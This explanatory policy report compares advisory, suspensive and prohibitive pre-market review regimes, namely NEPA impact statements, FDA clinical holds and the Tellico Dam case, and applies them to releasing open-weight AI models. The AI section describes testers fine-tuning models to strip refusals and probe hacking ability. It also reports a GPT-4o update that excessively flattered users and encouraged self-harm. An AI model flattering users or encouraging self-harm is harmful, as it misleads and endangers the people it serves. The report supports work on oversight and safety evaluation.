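# Advisory, suspensive and prohibitive pre-market review: precedents for evaluating open-weight AI models

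## What can a regulator's adverse finding do to a product before release?

Pre-market review is the official examination of a product, trial or construction project before it goes on sale or begins. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines and the trials that test them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews reactors, and federal agencies must study the environmental effects of their own larger decisions. Mergers, new chemicals and some scientific papers are also reviewed. Governments and developers have recently begun testing some AI models for dangerous abilities before release. The hardest case is a model whose developer plans to let anyone download it.

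Any such review can end in an adverse finding, in which the reviewer concludes that the product, trial or project carries unacceptable risk, or risk that nobody has examined well enough. What happens next depends on the law governing the review, and much less on how alarming the finding is.

### Three legal effects

A finding is advisory when the law requires someone to make or consider it but leaves the decision-maker free to go ahead. The standard American example is the environmental impact statement (EIS), a report that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires before any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Court said that the Forest Service could have issued the permit without violating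 NEPA even if the area would lose its entire herd of mule deer, because the Act requires only that the decision be informed.

A suspensive finding stops the activity until the stated problems are resolved. The FDA's clinical hold works this way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running.

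Under a prohibitive regime, the activity is unlawful until the regulator approves it. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* (2016) bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. An adverse finding therefore leaves the existing ban in place, and only a favourable one lifts it.

One regulator can issue findings with different effects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, FDA comments on a planned trial are "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them. The sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) may therefore ignore a concern the FDA raises in a comment, but must comply if the same concern comes with a hold order.

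### Four other settings

Besides legal effect, a review regime has four other settings: the default rule, the burden of proof, who makes the decision, and whether anyone can undo the activity once it has started.

The default rule determines what the law allows if the reviewer does not respond by the deadline. *New Drug Development*, a glossary from the training vendor ComplianceOnline, gives the FDA's initial review period for drug trials as 30 days. If the FDA does not impose a hold in that time, the sponsor may begin. A new drug, however, cannot be sold until the FDA approves it. If an overworked agency fails to act, trials can therefore start, but new drugs stay off the market.

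The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and so who loses if there isn't enough. A company that wants to sell a drug must submit full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. For a clinical hold, the burden starts with the FDA. According to FDA's *Clinical Hold / Refusal to File Meetings*, the agency must determine that the study may pose significant risks to its human subjects or is otherwise seriously deficient. That burden is fairly light, because "may" requires much less than proof of harm, and a badly prepared application can count against the sponsor even if nobody has shown any danger. ComplianceOnline says the FDA's drug center uses a hold when it "cannot confirm" that the trial avoids unreasonable risk, which would put a good part of the burden on the sponsor.

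The FDA both examines a trial and issues any hold on it. The Forest Service likewise prepared the ski resort study, with help from state and county officials, and decided on the permit. But the Forest Service was also responsible by statute for providing outdoor recreation, and it could weigh skiing against deer. The FDA's review of a trial has no close counterpart to that. In other arrangements the reviewer only reports, and a minister, a court or the company itself decides. A severe finding may then go to someone with strong reasons to discount it.

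The last setting is reversibility. The FDA can place a hold on a running trial, so a danger it overlooks in the first month need not continue to the end of the study. This makes it easier to accept a rule that lets a trial begin unless the FDA objects. If nobody can stop or reverse an activity, only a review before it begins can prevent the harm. Congress had some of this in mind in 1969 when it passed NEPA, which requires each EIS to list any irreversible commitments of resources the project would involve.

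### Why the same label can cover different regimes

Suppose two laws each allow a regulator to suspend a product. The first gives the regulator 30 days, requires it to identify a specific danger, and makes it lift the order once the developer fixes that danger. Under the second, there is no deadline, and the suspension lasts until the developer proves the product safe. Both laws are formally suspensive, but a developer who cannot prove its product safe will find the second hard to distinguish from a ban.

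Permits vary just as much. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) distinguishes specific permits, which an agency writes for one applicant after extensive fact-finding, from general permits, which an agency issues for a whole category of activity. ACUS's *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), a recommendation from the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, makes the same distinction and adds that many programs could fall between the two. Both kinds of permit are prohibitive in that the activity is unlawful without one. But a firm that meets the published conditions of a general permit may have little contact with the regulator, while an applicant for a specific permit can wait through a long investigation without knowing the result.

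Even when a review is only advisory, a court can overturn an approval because it finds the review inadequate. The federal Surface Transportation Board prepared an EIS for an 88-mile railway in Utah and approved the line. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*, an appeals court overturned both the EIS and the approval because it thought the Board had failed to examine all the foreseeable effects. The Supreme Court upheld the EIS in 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The opinion, quoted in the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), calls NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

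The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts had for decades made NEPA into a tool for defeating infrastructure projects. Cato is a libertarian think tank with an interest in that argument, but the railway's history does show how NEPA could be used this way. The appeals court was able to block the line for a time because it thought the EIS incomplete, although the harm the EIS predicted gave no court grounds to block it. An agency can therefore get into more trouble for leaving out a harm than for predicting it and going ahead.

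### A government decision or a private product

These regimes also differ in what they examine, which limits what anyone can infer from them. An EIS examines a government decision, while drug and reactor reviews examine something an applicant, usually a private company, wants to sell or build.

The ski resort shows how easily advisory and prohibitive review can be confused, because it was subject to both. A private company, Methow Recreation, wanted to build on about 3,900 acres of public land on a mountain called Sandy Butte and on adjoining land of its own. The Forest Service's decision on whether to grant a permit for the public land triggered the EIS. The permit alone did not allow construction, which also required a further environmental analysis and the agency's approval of a master plan. The regime was prohibitive because the company could not build without approval, but the EIS within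 it was advisory because the agency had no duty to refuse based on what the report predicted. A private project that needs no federal money, land or permission ordinarily gets no EIS.

These precedents are useful for comparing legal effects: what happened to the activity when the reviewer reported a danger, how long it took, and whether the people involved complied. They don't show that an AI model resembles a ski resort or a pill.

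### Open weights and pre-release evaluation

An AI language model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers and some code that runs them. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, notes that people often call such models "open source", although most come without their training data and training code.

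The usual alternative to releasing the weights is to keep them on the company's own computers and offer the model as an online service, through a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). The company can then filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Filters on a company's servers do not apply to downloaded copies, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the refusals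 that a developer trains into a model are much easier to remove once people hold the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access from purely internal use to full openness and places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. Staged release means moving along that spectrum in steps, for instance from a monitored service to downloadable weights.

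A pre-release evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. Testers ask what the model could contribute to a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether it refuses to help, and how hard its refusals are to bypass. The last question matters most for open-weight models, so testers also try fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, to remove the refusals and then test what the model can do without them. They do this because, as Tse and colleagues explain, ordinary tests, which send the model questions and grade its answers, give only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. Tampering with the weights gets closer to the worst case, though a determined attacker may still have more data and patience than the testers.

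The AI company Thinking Machines has described one complete evaluation of this kind. Before publishing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, it tested them internally for weapons-related knowledge, hacking and general misuse, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's own account, reports that even the fine-tuned versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models give. Thinking Machines itself decided to release the models.

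That conclusion depends largely on the phrase "compared with existing open-weight models", as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025 show. On one set of biology questions, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, which sounds worrying, but other open-weight models did about as well, which makes the added danger seem small. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each looks acceptable compared with the one before.

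### When the evaluation goes badly

An adverse finding about a model is usually a description of what it can do rather than a plain verdict of "unsafe". Government testers gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a simulated corporate network to attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and 28.5 for the leading US models. The testers concluded that, if directed and given initial network access, it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Someone must still be made responsible for judging whether that risk is unacceptable.

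A finding cannot affect a product's release if it comes afterward. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, is dated July 8, but the model's weights had been public since June 16.

Some developers have already set out how an adverse finding would affect their own releases. Tse and colleagues recommend a "red zone" in which the developer suspends or postpones publication until it has evaluated the model again, which would have suspensive effect but no legal force. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a policy in December 2026 with three tiers, which it applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in a given area, DeepSeek may release it after the applicable safety tests, much as if it held a general permit.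 A model that matches or beats that reference needs extra analysis, mitigation and approval. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that, at the global frontier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient margin of safety. This rule is prohibitive and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

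A committee inside DeepSeek, however, makes the decision. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, from management, product and operations as well as safety and legal teams, and brings in outside experts when it sees a need. Liu doubts that companies will reliably enforce such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

Governments could impose their own rules. In 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, set out the options in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They included banning wide distribution, requiring staged release, monitoring continuously, leaving openness alone and actively promoting it. Restriction might keep dangerous tools from people who could not build them. It would also slow research, including safety research, and would achieve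 less if other countries kept publishing models. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an American ban would let Chinese models dominate and worsen the risk.

Suppose an evaluator reports, a week before the planned release of an open-weight model, that the model can break into company networks unaided once its refusals are removed. Lawmakers must decide which of three consequences should follow such a finding. They could require the developer to consider the report but let it decide whether to release the model. They could order the developer to wait until it has dealt with the problem, or forbid release unless a regulator approves. They must also decide who has to prove what, and what happens if the evaluation is unfinished on the release date.

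## What happens when an environmental impact statement predicts serious harm?

NEPA lets an agency approve a project no matter what harm its environmental impact statement predicts. But lawsuits over whether agencies prepared these statements properly have delayed dams, mines and railways for years.

### From proposal to decision

When a federal agency proposes to build, fund or approve something, it first decides how closely it has to study the environmental effects. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that NEPA created to advise the President, explains the options under the statute in its rule *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). An agency can exclude whole categories of action that normally have no significant effect. If a particular action probably has no significant effect, or the effect is unknown, the agency writes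 a shorter study called an environmental assessment. The assessment can lead to either a published finding of no significant impact or an EIS. If the agency expects a significant effect, it must prepare a full EIS.

The next step is scoping. The agency announces the EIS and decides which effects and alternatives to study, usually after hearing from other agencies and the public. If it leaves out a harm at this stage, that harm may never be properly estimated. In the Utah railway case, most of the later trouble arose because the Surface Transportation Board considered new oil wells and refineries to be separate projects that it did not have to study in full.

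The agency then publishes a draft and invites comments. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Board issued its draft in October 2020, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published the final EIS in August 2021. The majority said the EIS was more than 3,600 pages long. Justice Sotomayor, who wrote separately, said the report itself was 600 pages and the rest was appendices and replies to comments.

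Comments on an EIS can include a much worse forecast than the agency's own. The EIS for the Washington ski resort compared five levels of development, from none at all to 16 lifts and 10,500 skiers. The Forest Service thought the local deer herd might shrink by 15 percent. The state's Department of Game commented that the herd, of more than 30,000 animals, could lose over half its number, and that Washington businesses could lose more than $3 million a year in hunting income. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, the Forest Service kept its own estimate but summarised the state's view in the final EIS, so readers could see the disagreement.

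The process ends with a record of decision, in which the agency states what it chose, which alternatives it considered and what it will do to reduce the harm. For the ski resort, the regional forester followed the EIS's recommendation and chose the second-largest plan, with 16 lifts and 8,200 skiers. The forester also told the national forest's staff to find and carry out measures to protect the air and the deer.

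Under section 309 of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews and publicly comments on other agencies' environmental impact statements. If it finds a proposed action unsatisfactory for public health or the environment, it must refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality. A referral brings the dispute to the White House, where the President can settle it, but the Council cannot do so alone. In its 2026 rule, the Council describes its role in referrals as advisory and adds that another statute allows it to assist agencies but not to command them. An EPA objection therefore leads only to further advice unless the President intervenes.

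### Why the prediction does not bind

In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected two arguments that would have given an EIS much more force. The opponents of the ski resort had won with both in the appeals court. They argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the harm before it could issue a permit, and that if the agency lacked good information about the deer, it had to work out the worst case.

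The Court agreed that an EIS must discuss in detail how to reduce each harm. Without that discussion nobody could judge how serious the harm was, because damage that can be repaired at small public expense is less serious than damage that can only be reduced at huge expense. But NEPA does not require anyone to adopt the measures an EIS discusses. The Court also saw a practical problem with making the Forest Service wait for a finished plan to reduce the harm. Most of the expected damage would come from private building outside the forest, where new houses would burn wood for heat and cover the deer's winter range. Only the county and the state could control that building, so the Forest Service would be unable to act until they did.

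The worst-case argument failed because the Council on Environmental Quality no longer required a worst-case analysis when information was missing. In 1986 it had replaced that requirement with a duty to summarise the credible scientific evidence and assess the likely effects by generally accepted methods. The Court thought the Council had good reason for the change, since a worst-case analysis could distort a decision by giving too much weight to highly speculative harms.

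A prediction of serious harm can still stop a project if another law gives it that effect. The Court mentioned the Endangered Species Act and a transportation law that lets the government take public parkland for a project only if there is no prudent and feasible alternative. Those laws set tests that the project itself must pass, whereas NEPA sets requirements only for the report.

NEPA has no test for deciding whether the predicted harm should stop a project, so the outcome depends largely on the agency's own statute. Federal railway law favours approval, requiring the Surface Transportation Board to approve a new line unless the line is inconsistent with "public convenience and necessity". The EIS for the Utah railway predicted significant harm to wetlands, land use and recreation, but the Board approved the line because it thought the transport and economic benefits were greater. One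 member dissented, arguing that the Board could refuse a railway whose entire purpose was to increase oil production.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a company refused approval can argue in court that the agency gave environmental harm too much weight, but an opponent of an approved project cannot use NEPA to argue that the agency gave it too little. The opponent has to challenge the environmental impact statement instead.

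### How lawsuits gave the report suspensive force

It is unclear whether anyone in 1970 expected such legal challenges. The U.S. Supreme Court has noted a debate over whether Congress and the President intended courts to review compliance with NEPA at all. An appeals court ruled in a 1971 nuclear licensing case that they could, and the Supreme Court has accepted this ever since.

A lawsuit over an EIS can halt a project even though the EIS is only advisory. The challenger typically argues that the agency acted arbitrarily because its EIS left out a significant effect or a workable alternative. A judge who agrees can cancel the approval or forbid construction until the agency has completed the missing analysis. The agency may then reach the same decision as before, but only after more study, more comments and possibly another lawsuit.

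Agencies learned to protect themselves by studying more. In 2025 the Court's majority complained that agencies afraid of litigation had taken ever more time and written ever longer statements. This was sensible for the agencies, because adding a chapter was less trouble than having an approval cancelled.

The lawsuits over the Utah railway took much longer than the Board's review, and a faster EIS would not have shortened them. The seven counties behind the project applied in May 2020, and the Board gave its final approval 19 months later, in December 2021. Opponents sued, and the appeals court cancelled the approval in 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025, 41 months after the Board's approval, and construction had still not begun.

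Some delays have been far longer. Lawyers who represented mining interests wrote in Bloomberg Law that NEPA delays and litigation had held up production at the Kensington gold mine in Alaska for 17 years. They had an obvious reason to choose a striking example, and their figure combines time spent on studies with time spent in court.

### The Tellico Dam

The Tellico Dam in Tennessee faced both kinds of obstacle, first an inadequate EIS and then a law that forbade the harm itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building it in 1967, before NEPA existed. The dam would help control floods, generate enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes and attract development to a poor area. It would also turn a shallow, fast river into a reservoir more than 30 miles long and flood some 16,500 acres, much of it good farmland. According to the reference publisher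 EBSCO, the opponents included farmers who would lose their land, fishermen, canoeists and some Cherokee, to whom the river was sacred.

Opponents of the Tellico Dam sued the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and a district court ordered the TVA to stop construction until it had filed a proper environmental impact statement (EIS). About two years later, in late 1973, the court found the final EIS adequate and let construction resume, because NEPA required the TVA only to describe what the dam would do to the valley.

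But a few months earlier, a zoologist named David Etnier had discovered a three-inch fish in the river, the snail darter. That December Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which requires every federal agency to ensure that its actions do not jeopardise an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. In 1975 the Secretary of the Interior listed the snail darter as endangered and determined that it apparently lived only in the stretch of river the reservoir would flood.

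Under NEPA, the TVA could decide whether the dam was worth the damage. The new Act took that decision away from it. The Secretary decided whether the fish was endangered and what habitat it needed, and the Act set the legal consequences. The TVA tried moving some of the fish to another river, but the Secretary was not satisfied that they would survive there. It also argued that Congress could not have meant the Act to cover a dam already more than half built.

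In 1976 a district judge accepted that closing the Tellico Dam would very probably jeopardise the snail darter, an endangered fish, but refused to stop the work. The project was about 80 percent complete, and abandoning it would have wasted some $53 million of the $78 million already spent. The appeals court reversed him in January 1977. It forbade completion until Congress exempted the dam or the government either took the fish off the endangered list or redrew its critical habitat.

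The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *TVA v. Hill* (1978), after Congress had spent more than $100 million and the dam was ready to operate. The Court admitted that this might look odd, but found that the Act made no exception for expensive or nearly finished projects. Congress had deliberately dropped earlier wording that told agencies to protect species only as far as was practicable. Congress had also kept funding the dam every year, and its appropriations committees had said repeatedly that the Act should not stop it. The Court held that this did not exempt the dam, because Congress does not repeal a law merely by funding a project that conflicts with it.

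In 1979 Congress passed an explicit exemption in a spending bill, and the TVA closed the gates and filled the reservoir. The prohibition had lasted less than three years from the appeals court's order, not vastly longer than the halt under NEPA. But the TVA could end the NEPA halt by writing a better report, while it needed an act of Congress to end the prohibition.

The first halt may also have made the second possible, because without it the TVA might have flooded the valley before anyone listed the fish, or even found it. But nobody had asked for the delay to protect the fish, and a longer EIS might not have revealed a species that no biologist had yet described.

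### What the 2023 deadlines and *Seven County* change

Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to shorten reviews. As the U.S. Supreme Court explains, an agency must now finish an EIS within two years and keep it to 150 pages. These limits do not apply to any lawsuit that follows, and a project is not approved by default if the agency misses the deadline. The page limit is also in some tension with the old case law, because a shorter report leaves out more, and challengers looked for omissions.

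The *Seven County* decision makes courts less likely to reject an EIS because of what it omits. Courts must now give agencies "substantial deference" on how detailed an EIS should be, which alternatives are feasible and how far to follow indirect effects. An agency must still study the project's own effects, including those that appear later or far away, such as polluted runoff that kills fish many miles downstream. It need not study a separate project that the first one encourages, such as a housing estate that might be built near a new highway.

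This excluded what was possibly the railway's largest effect. The Board had estimated that the extra oil could add greenhouse-gas emissions equal to 0.04 to 0.1 percent of the world total, and the upper figure is about what Sweden emits. But the Board had no authority over oil wells or refineries, and the Court held that it did not need to take the analysis further.

The change to the remedy affects suspensive force most directly. Even if an EIS is deficient, a court does not have to cancel the approval, at least if there is no reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a law firm's summary, concludes that a court can send an agency back to do more analysis and leave its approval in force. Construction could then continue while the agency corrects the report. Challengers will often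 find it hard to show that more analysis might have changed the agency's decision, particularly if the agency wanted the project from the start.

Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed the law. Perkins Coie reads it as reaffirming the Court's earlier cases. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says the Court may have clarified the standard, modified it or announced an entirely new one. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but only five joined the main opinion. The other three would have decided the case on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject a railway because of what oil companies and their customers might do. Justice Sotomayor, writing for them, thought the majority had relied unnecessarily on policy.

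Challengers can still persuade a court to overturn an approval if the agency ignored a significant effect of the project itself or did not reasonably explain its decision. The appeals court had found other faults with the railway's approval, including unexplained errors about the effects of extra trains on the Colorado River and violations of statutes other than NEPA. The Supreme Court had agreed to review only the question about oil wells and refineries.

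### The federal rules in 2026

For decades, most of the detailed procedure came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 under an order by President Carter. They specified, for example, whom an agency had to ask for comments on a draft and how it had to answer them. The Council has since repealed the regulations. *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Venable, attributes the repeal partly to a 2024 federal appeals court ruling that the Council had no authority to issue binding NEPA rules. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025. The Council withdrew the regulations in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final on January 8, 2026. It had received about 108,000 written comments, some 90,000 of them form letters, and made no changes in response.

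The statute and the 2023 limits still stand, but each agency now works mainly from its own procedures, many of which date from the summer of 2025. The law firm Pillsbury describes the result as decentralised. The Council supplies a template and guidance that agencies may ignore. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*, under the September 2025 version agencies need to consider only the proposed action, in line with *Seven County*. How much scoping a project gets, and how much say the public has over a draft, can therefore depend on which agency is in charge.

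Congress may soon change the process again. On November 19, 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (Johansson, 2026, *Senate Permitting Bill*). The bill would tighten the timetables for reviews under NEPA and the Endangered Species Act. Its supporters blame long reviews for delays to energy, mining and transmission projects, while critics fear that shorter reviews and narrower access to the courts would let environmental harm escape scrutiny (Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). In late November the bill still had to pass the House, and Reed thought environmental objections could complicate its passage (2026, *Bipartisan permitting bill sparks fight over costs, environmental protections*).

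### Better projects or more delay?

The majority in *Seven County* thought that NEPA, as some courts had applied it, mostly caused delay. It wrote that fewer projects started, fewer finished, and those that went ahead often cost much more than necessary. Opponents had used the law against wind and solar farms as well as oil pipelines and mines. The justices cited a brief from the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for the clean-energy examples, but gave no figures for how many projects NEPA had stopped or how much it had raised costs.

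The railway and the Kensington mine fit this account, but they don't show how common such delays are. People hear about an EIS mainly when someone disputes it, and a case that reaches the Supreme Court has nearly always taken years. Estimating the usual delay would require data on all the statements that agencies completed, including those that nobody challenged.

Agencies' record in the Supreme Court is misleading for a similar reason. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, counts eighteen NEPA cases there, and the environmental plaintiffs lost every one. But they were also the respondents in all eighteen, which means they had won in the court below. Because the Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, its record is considerable evidence of the justices' view of NEPA but very little evidence of how often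 agencies win in the lower courts, where most of these disputes end.

The argument for NEPA is that an advisory report can influence a decision before anyone sues. In the ski resort case, the U.S. Supreme Court described several ways this can happen. Officials have to look at the harm before they commit money, and they know the public will read the report. Other authorities also get early warning of problems that only they can solve. The county, for example, could have limited wood stoves and protected the deer's winter range. The Court thought these procedures were "almost certain to affect" what agencies decide, but it offered no more data for that than the later majority did for its complaints.

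The ski resort is only weak evidence that an EIS works. The regional forester rejected the largest plan and ordered protective measures, but the Forest Service might have done the same without the EIS. Tellico is also a poor test, because the TVA had been building for several years before it produced an adequate EIS, and by then it had little reason to consider a different dam or no dam at all.

Court records would not show many of NEPA's effects, good or bad. An engineer who expects a difficult EIS may move a road away from a wetland before the first public plan, and a company that expects one may never propose its mine. To find out which happens more often, researchers would need to compare similar projects that did and did not require a full EIS, looking at what got built as well as how long it took.

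## How does an FDA clinical hold stop a trial, and how is it lifted?

The FDA can delay a drug trial on its own authority, sometimes with a phone call, and the sponsor cannot give the drug to anyone new until the agency agrees. Under NEPA, by contrast, opponents usually have to sue to delay a project over a faulty report.

### The application and its 30 days

The ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines would prevent most trials of new drugs if applied strictly. A sponsor therefore files an investigational new drug application (IND). *SOPP 8201* (2023), FDA's manual on holds for staff at its biologics center, describes an IND as a request for an exemption from that ban. A hold keeps the sponsor from using the exemption.

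The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011) sets the 30-day limit and lets the FDA clear a trial to start sooner. That is a short time to review a file that covers animal tests, manufacturing and the trial plan. The biologics center, which handles gene therapies among other products, aims "as resources allow" to ask for missing information by day 21. Its reviewers send their recommendation to a division director at least two business days before the deadline, and the director decides. If day 30 falls on a weekend, staff must contact the sponsor by Friday, because by Monday the trial could lawfully have begun.

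### Grounds for a hold

Phase 1 trials, the first in people, mainly test safety. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the FDA to hold one on any of five grounds. The first is that participants would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". The second is that the doctors running the trial lack the training for it. The third is that the investigator brochure, which summarises earlier findings about the drug for them, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete. The fourth is that the application contains too little information to assess the risks. The fifth is that a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring.

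Only the first of these requires the FDA to conclude that the trial is too dangerous. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples that include a drug whose impurities the sponsor has not described well enough to judge the hazard, and a plan to dose every participant at the same time with a product that could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. A sponsor might fix the dosing plan by spacing out the doses, while describing the impurities could require months of laboratory work.

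In Phases 2 and 3, which test whether the drug works, the FDA can use the same five grounds and a sixth, that the trial's plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". When the agency wrote these rules in 1987, several commenters objected that it had no mandate to stop a trial for bad science alone. Another wanted it to review the design of Phase 1 trials too, arguing that a badly designed trial could hardly be safe. The FDA rejected both arguments in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. It reasoned that a late-phase trial that cannot meet its objectives exposes people to risk for nothing. But it did not want to impede innovation at the earliest stage, and accepted that a few poor Phase 1 studies would go ahead. It chose the word "clearly" to put a substantial burden on itself.

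The agency has much more discretion over trials that are not "adequate and well-controlled", the standard for evidence that a drug works. It can hold such a trial because the trial draws patients away from a better one, because another drug for the same patients looks more promising, or simply because the FDA Commissioner decides that the trial would not be in the public interest.

### From the first call to the last letter

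Before ordering a hold, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. In 1987, one commenter asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of any other. Another proposed that a hold unrelated to safety should not take effect until the sponsor had exhausted every appeal. The FDA refused because the deadline that protects sponsors from a slow agency gave its reviewers only 30 days to decide whether a trial could begin, and because sponsors could then change a running trial significantly without advance notice.

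If the talks fail, the division director orders the hold and identifies the trials it covers. The FDA then has up to 30 days to send a written explanation. It originally proposed 15 days, but thought that might be too short for a complete explanation. At the biologics center, the explanation must also tell the sponsor what steps to take.

The sponsor then submits a complete response, which answers every problem in the letter. The FDA has 30 calendar days to lift or maintain the hold and explain why. If it misses this deadline, the trial remains stopped until the FDA lifts the hold. This reverses the earlier default, under which the trial could proceed if the FDA did not act in time.

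According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency answered 263 of 288 sponsor responses to clinical holds within 30 days in fiscal year 2024. That was 91 percent, just above its goal of 90 percent. The preliminary figure for fiscal year 2025 was 89 percent.

These figures leave out some of the waiting. The FDA's 30 days to answer start only when the sponsor's response is complete, and the FDA decides whether it is. If the biologics center finds something missing, it has 30 days to tell the sponsor, and the hold continues. It can also continue a hold because the response reveals a new problem. Even a sponsor that can fix everything in a day could wait two months if the FDA takes the full 30 days to write its letter and another 30 to answer the response.

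A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, or take a procedural complaint to the agency's ombudsman. Lawsuits seem to be rare. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) describes one by Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, which complained in November 2019 that the FDA had put its trials on hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, though the lawsuit may not have been the reason.

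If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive. In 1987 it called this a way to "clear the books" and said it would first let the sponsor argue for keeping the application open. If the IND stays inactive for five years, the agency can propose to terminate it.

Termination is more severe than a hold because the sponsor must end all the trials and recall or otherwise dispose of unused supplies of the drug. eCFR's *Termination* (2026) gives the sponsor 30 days to answer a proposed termination and, if the FDA rejects the answer, 10 days to request a hearing. If the agency finds "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", it can terminate at once, with the hearing afterwards. It can still reinstate the IND if the sponsor removes the danger. A hold is therefore legally suspensive for as long as it lasts, but in practice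 it becomes a ban if the sponsor runs out of money before resolving the FDA's concerns.

### Partial holds and enrolled patients

A full hold stops everything under an IND, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as one trial, one dose or the recruitment of new patients. The FDA said in 1987, for example, that if one of six investigators was unqualified, it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's study.

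Patients already in a trial are generally supposed to come off the drug during a hold. But stopping a treatment suddenly can also be dangerous, and some patients may be getting better, so the FDA can allow them to continue in the interest of their safety.

The FDA imposed a partial hold on a Phase 2 trial of lorigerlimab, MacroGenics' drug for gynecologic cancers, after four patients had serious safety events, including one treatment-related death. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* reports that the company had already paused enrollment itself and told the FDA. Under the hold, no new patients could join, but current participants could keep taking the drug.

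A hold still matters when the sponsor has already stopped the trial, because only the FDA can lift it, and without one the company could resume whenever it likes. In such cases, the biologics center allows its staff to skip the usual attempt at a settlement.

### How often does the FDA impose holds?

The FDA's drug center received 1,410 new INDs in fiscal year 2013 and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold in the first 30 days. The most common reasons were problems with chemistry and manufacturing, followed by clinical problems and then animal toxicology. Hold rates were similar for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers. More than half of the applications on hold became active within a year.

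So the great majority of sponsors could start on time, and holds delayed trials more often than they ended them. But these figures exclude holds on trials already under way. They also can't show how many holds were justified, because nobody knows what would have happened to the participants had the trials gone ahead. A sponsor that never responded to a hold might have had a dangerous drug, or might only have lost its funding.

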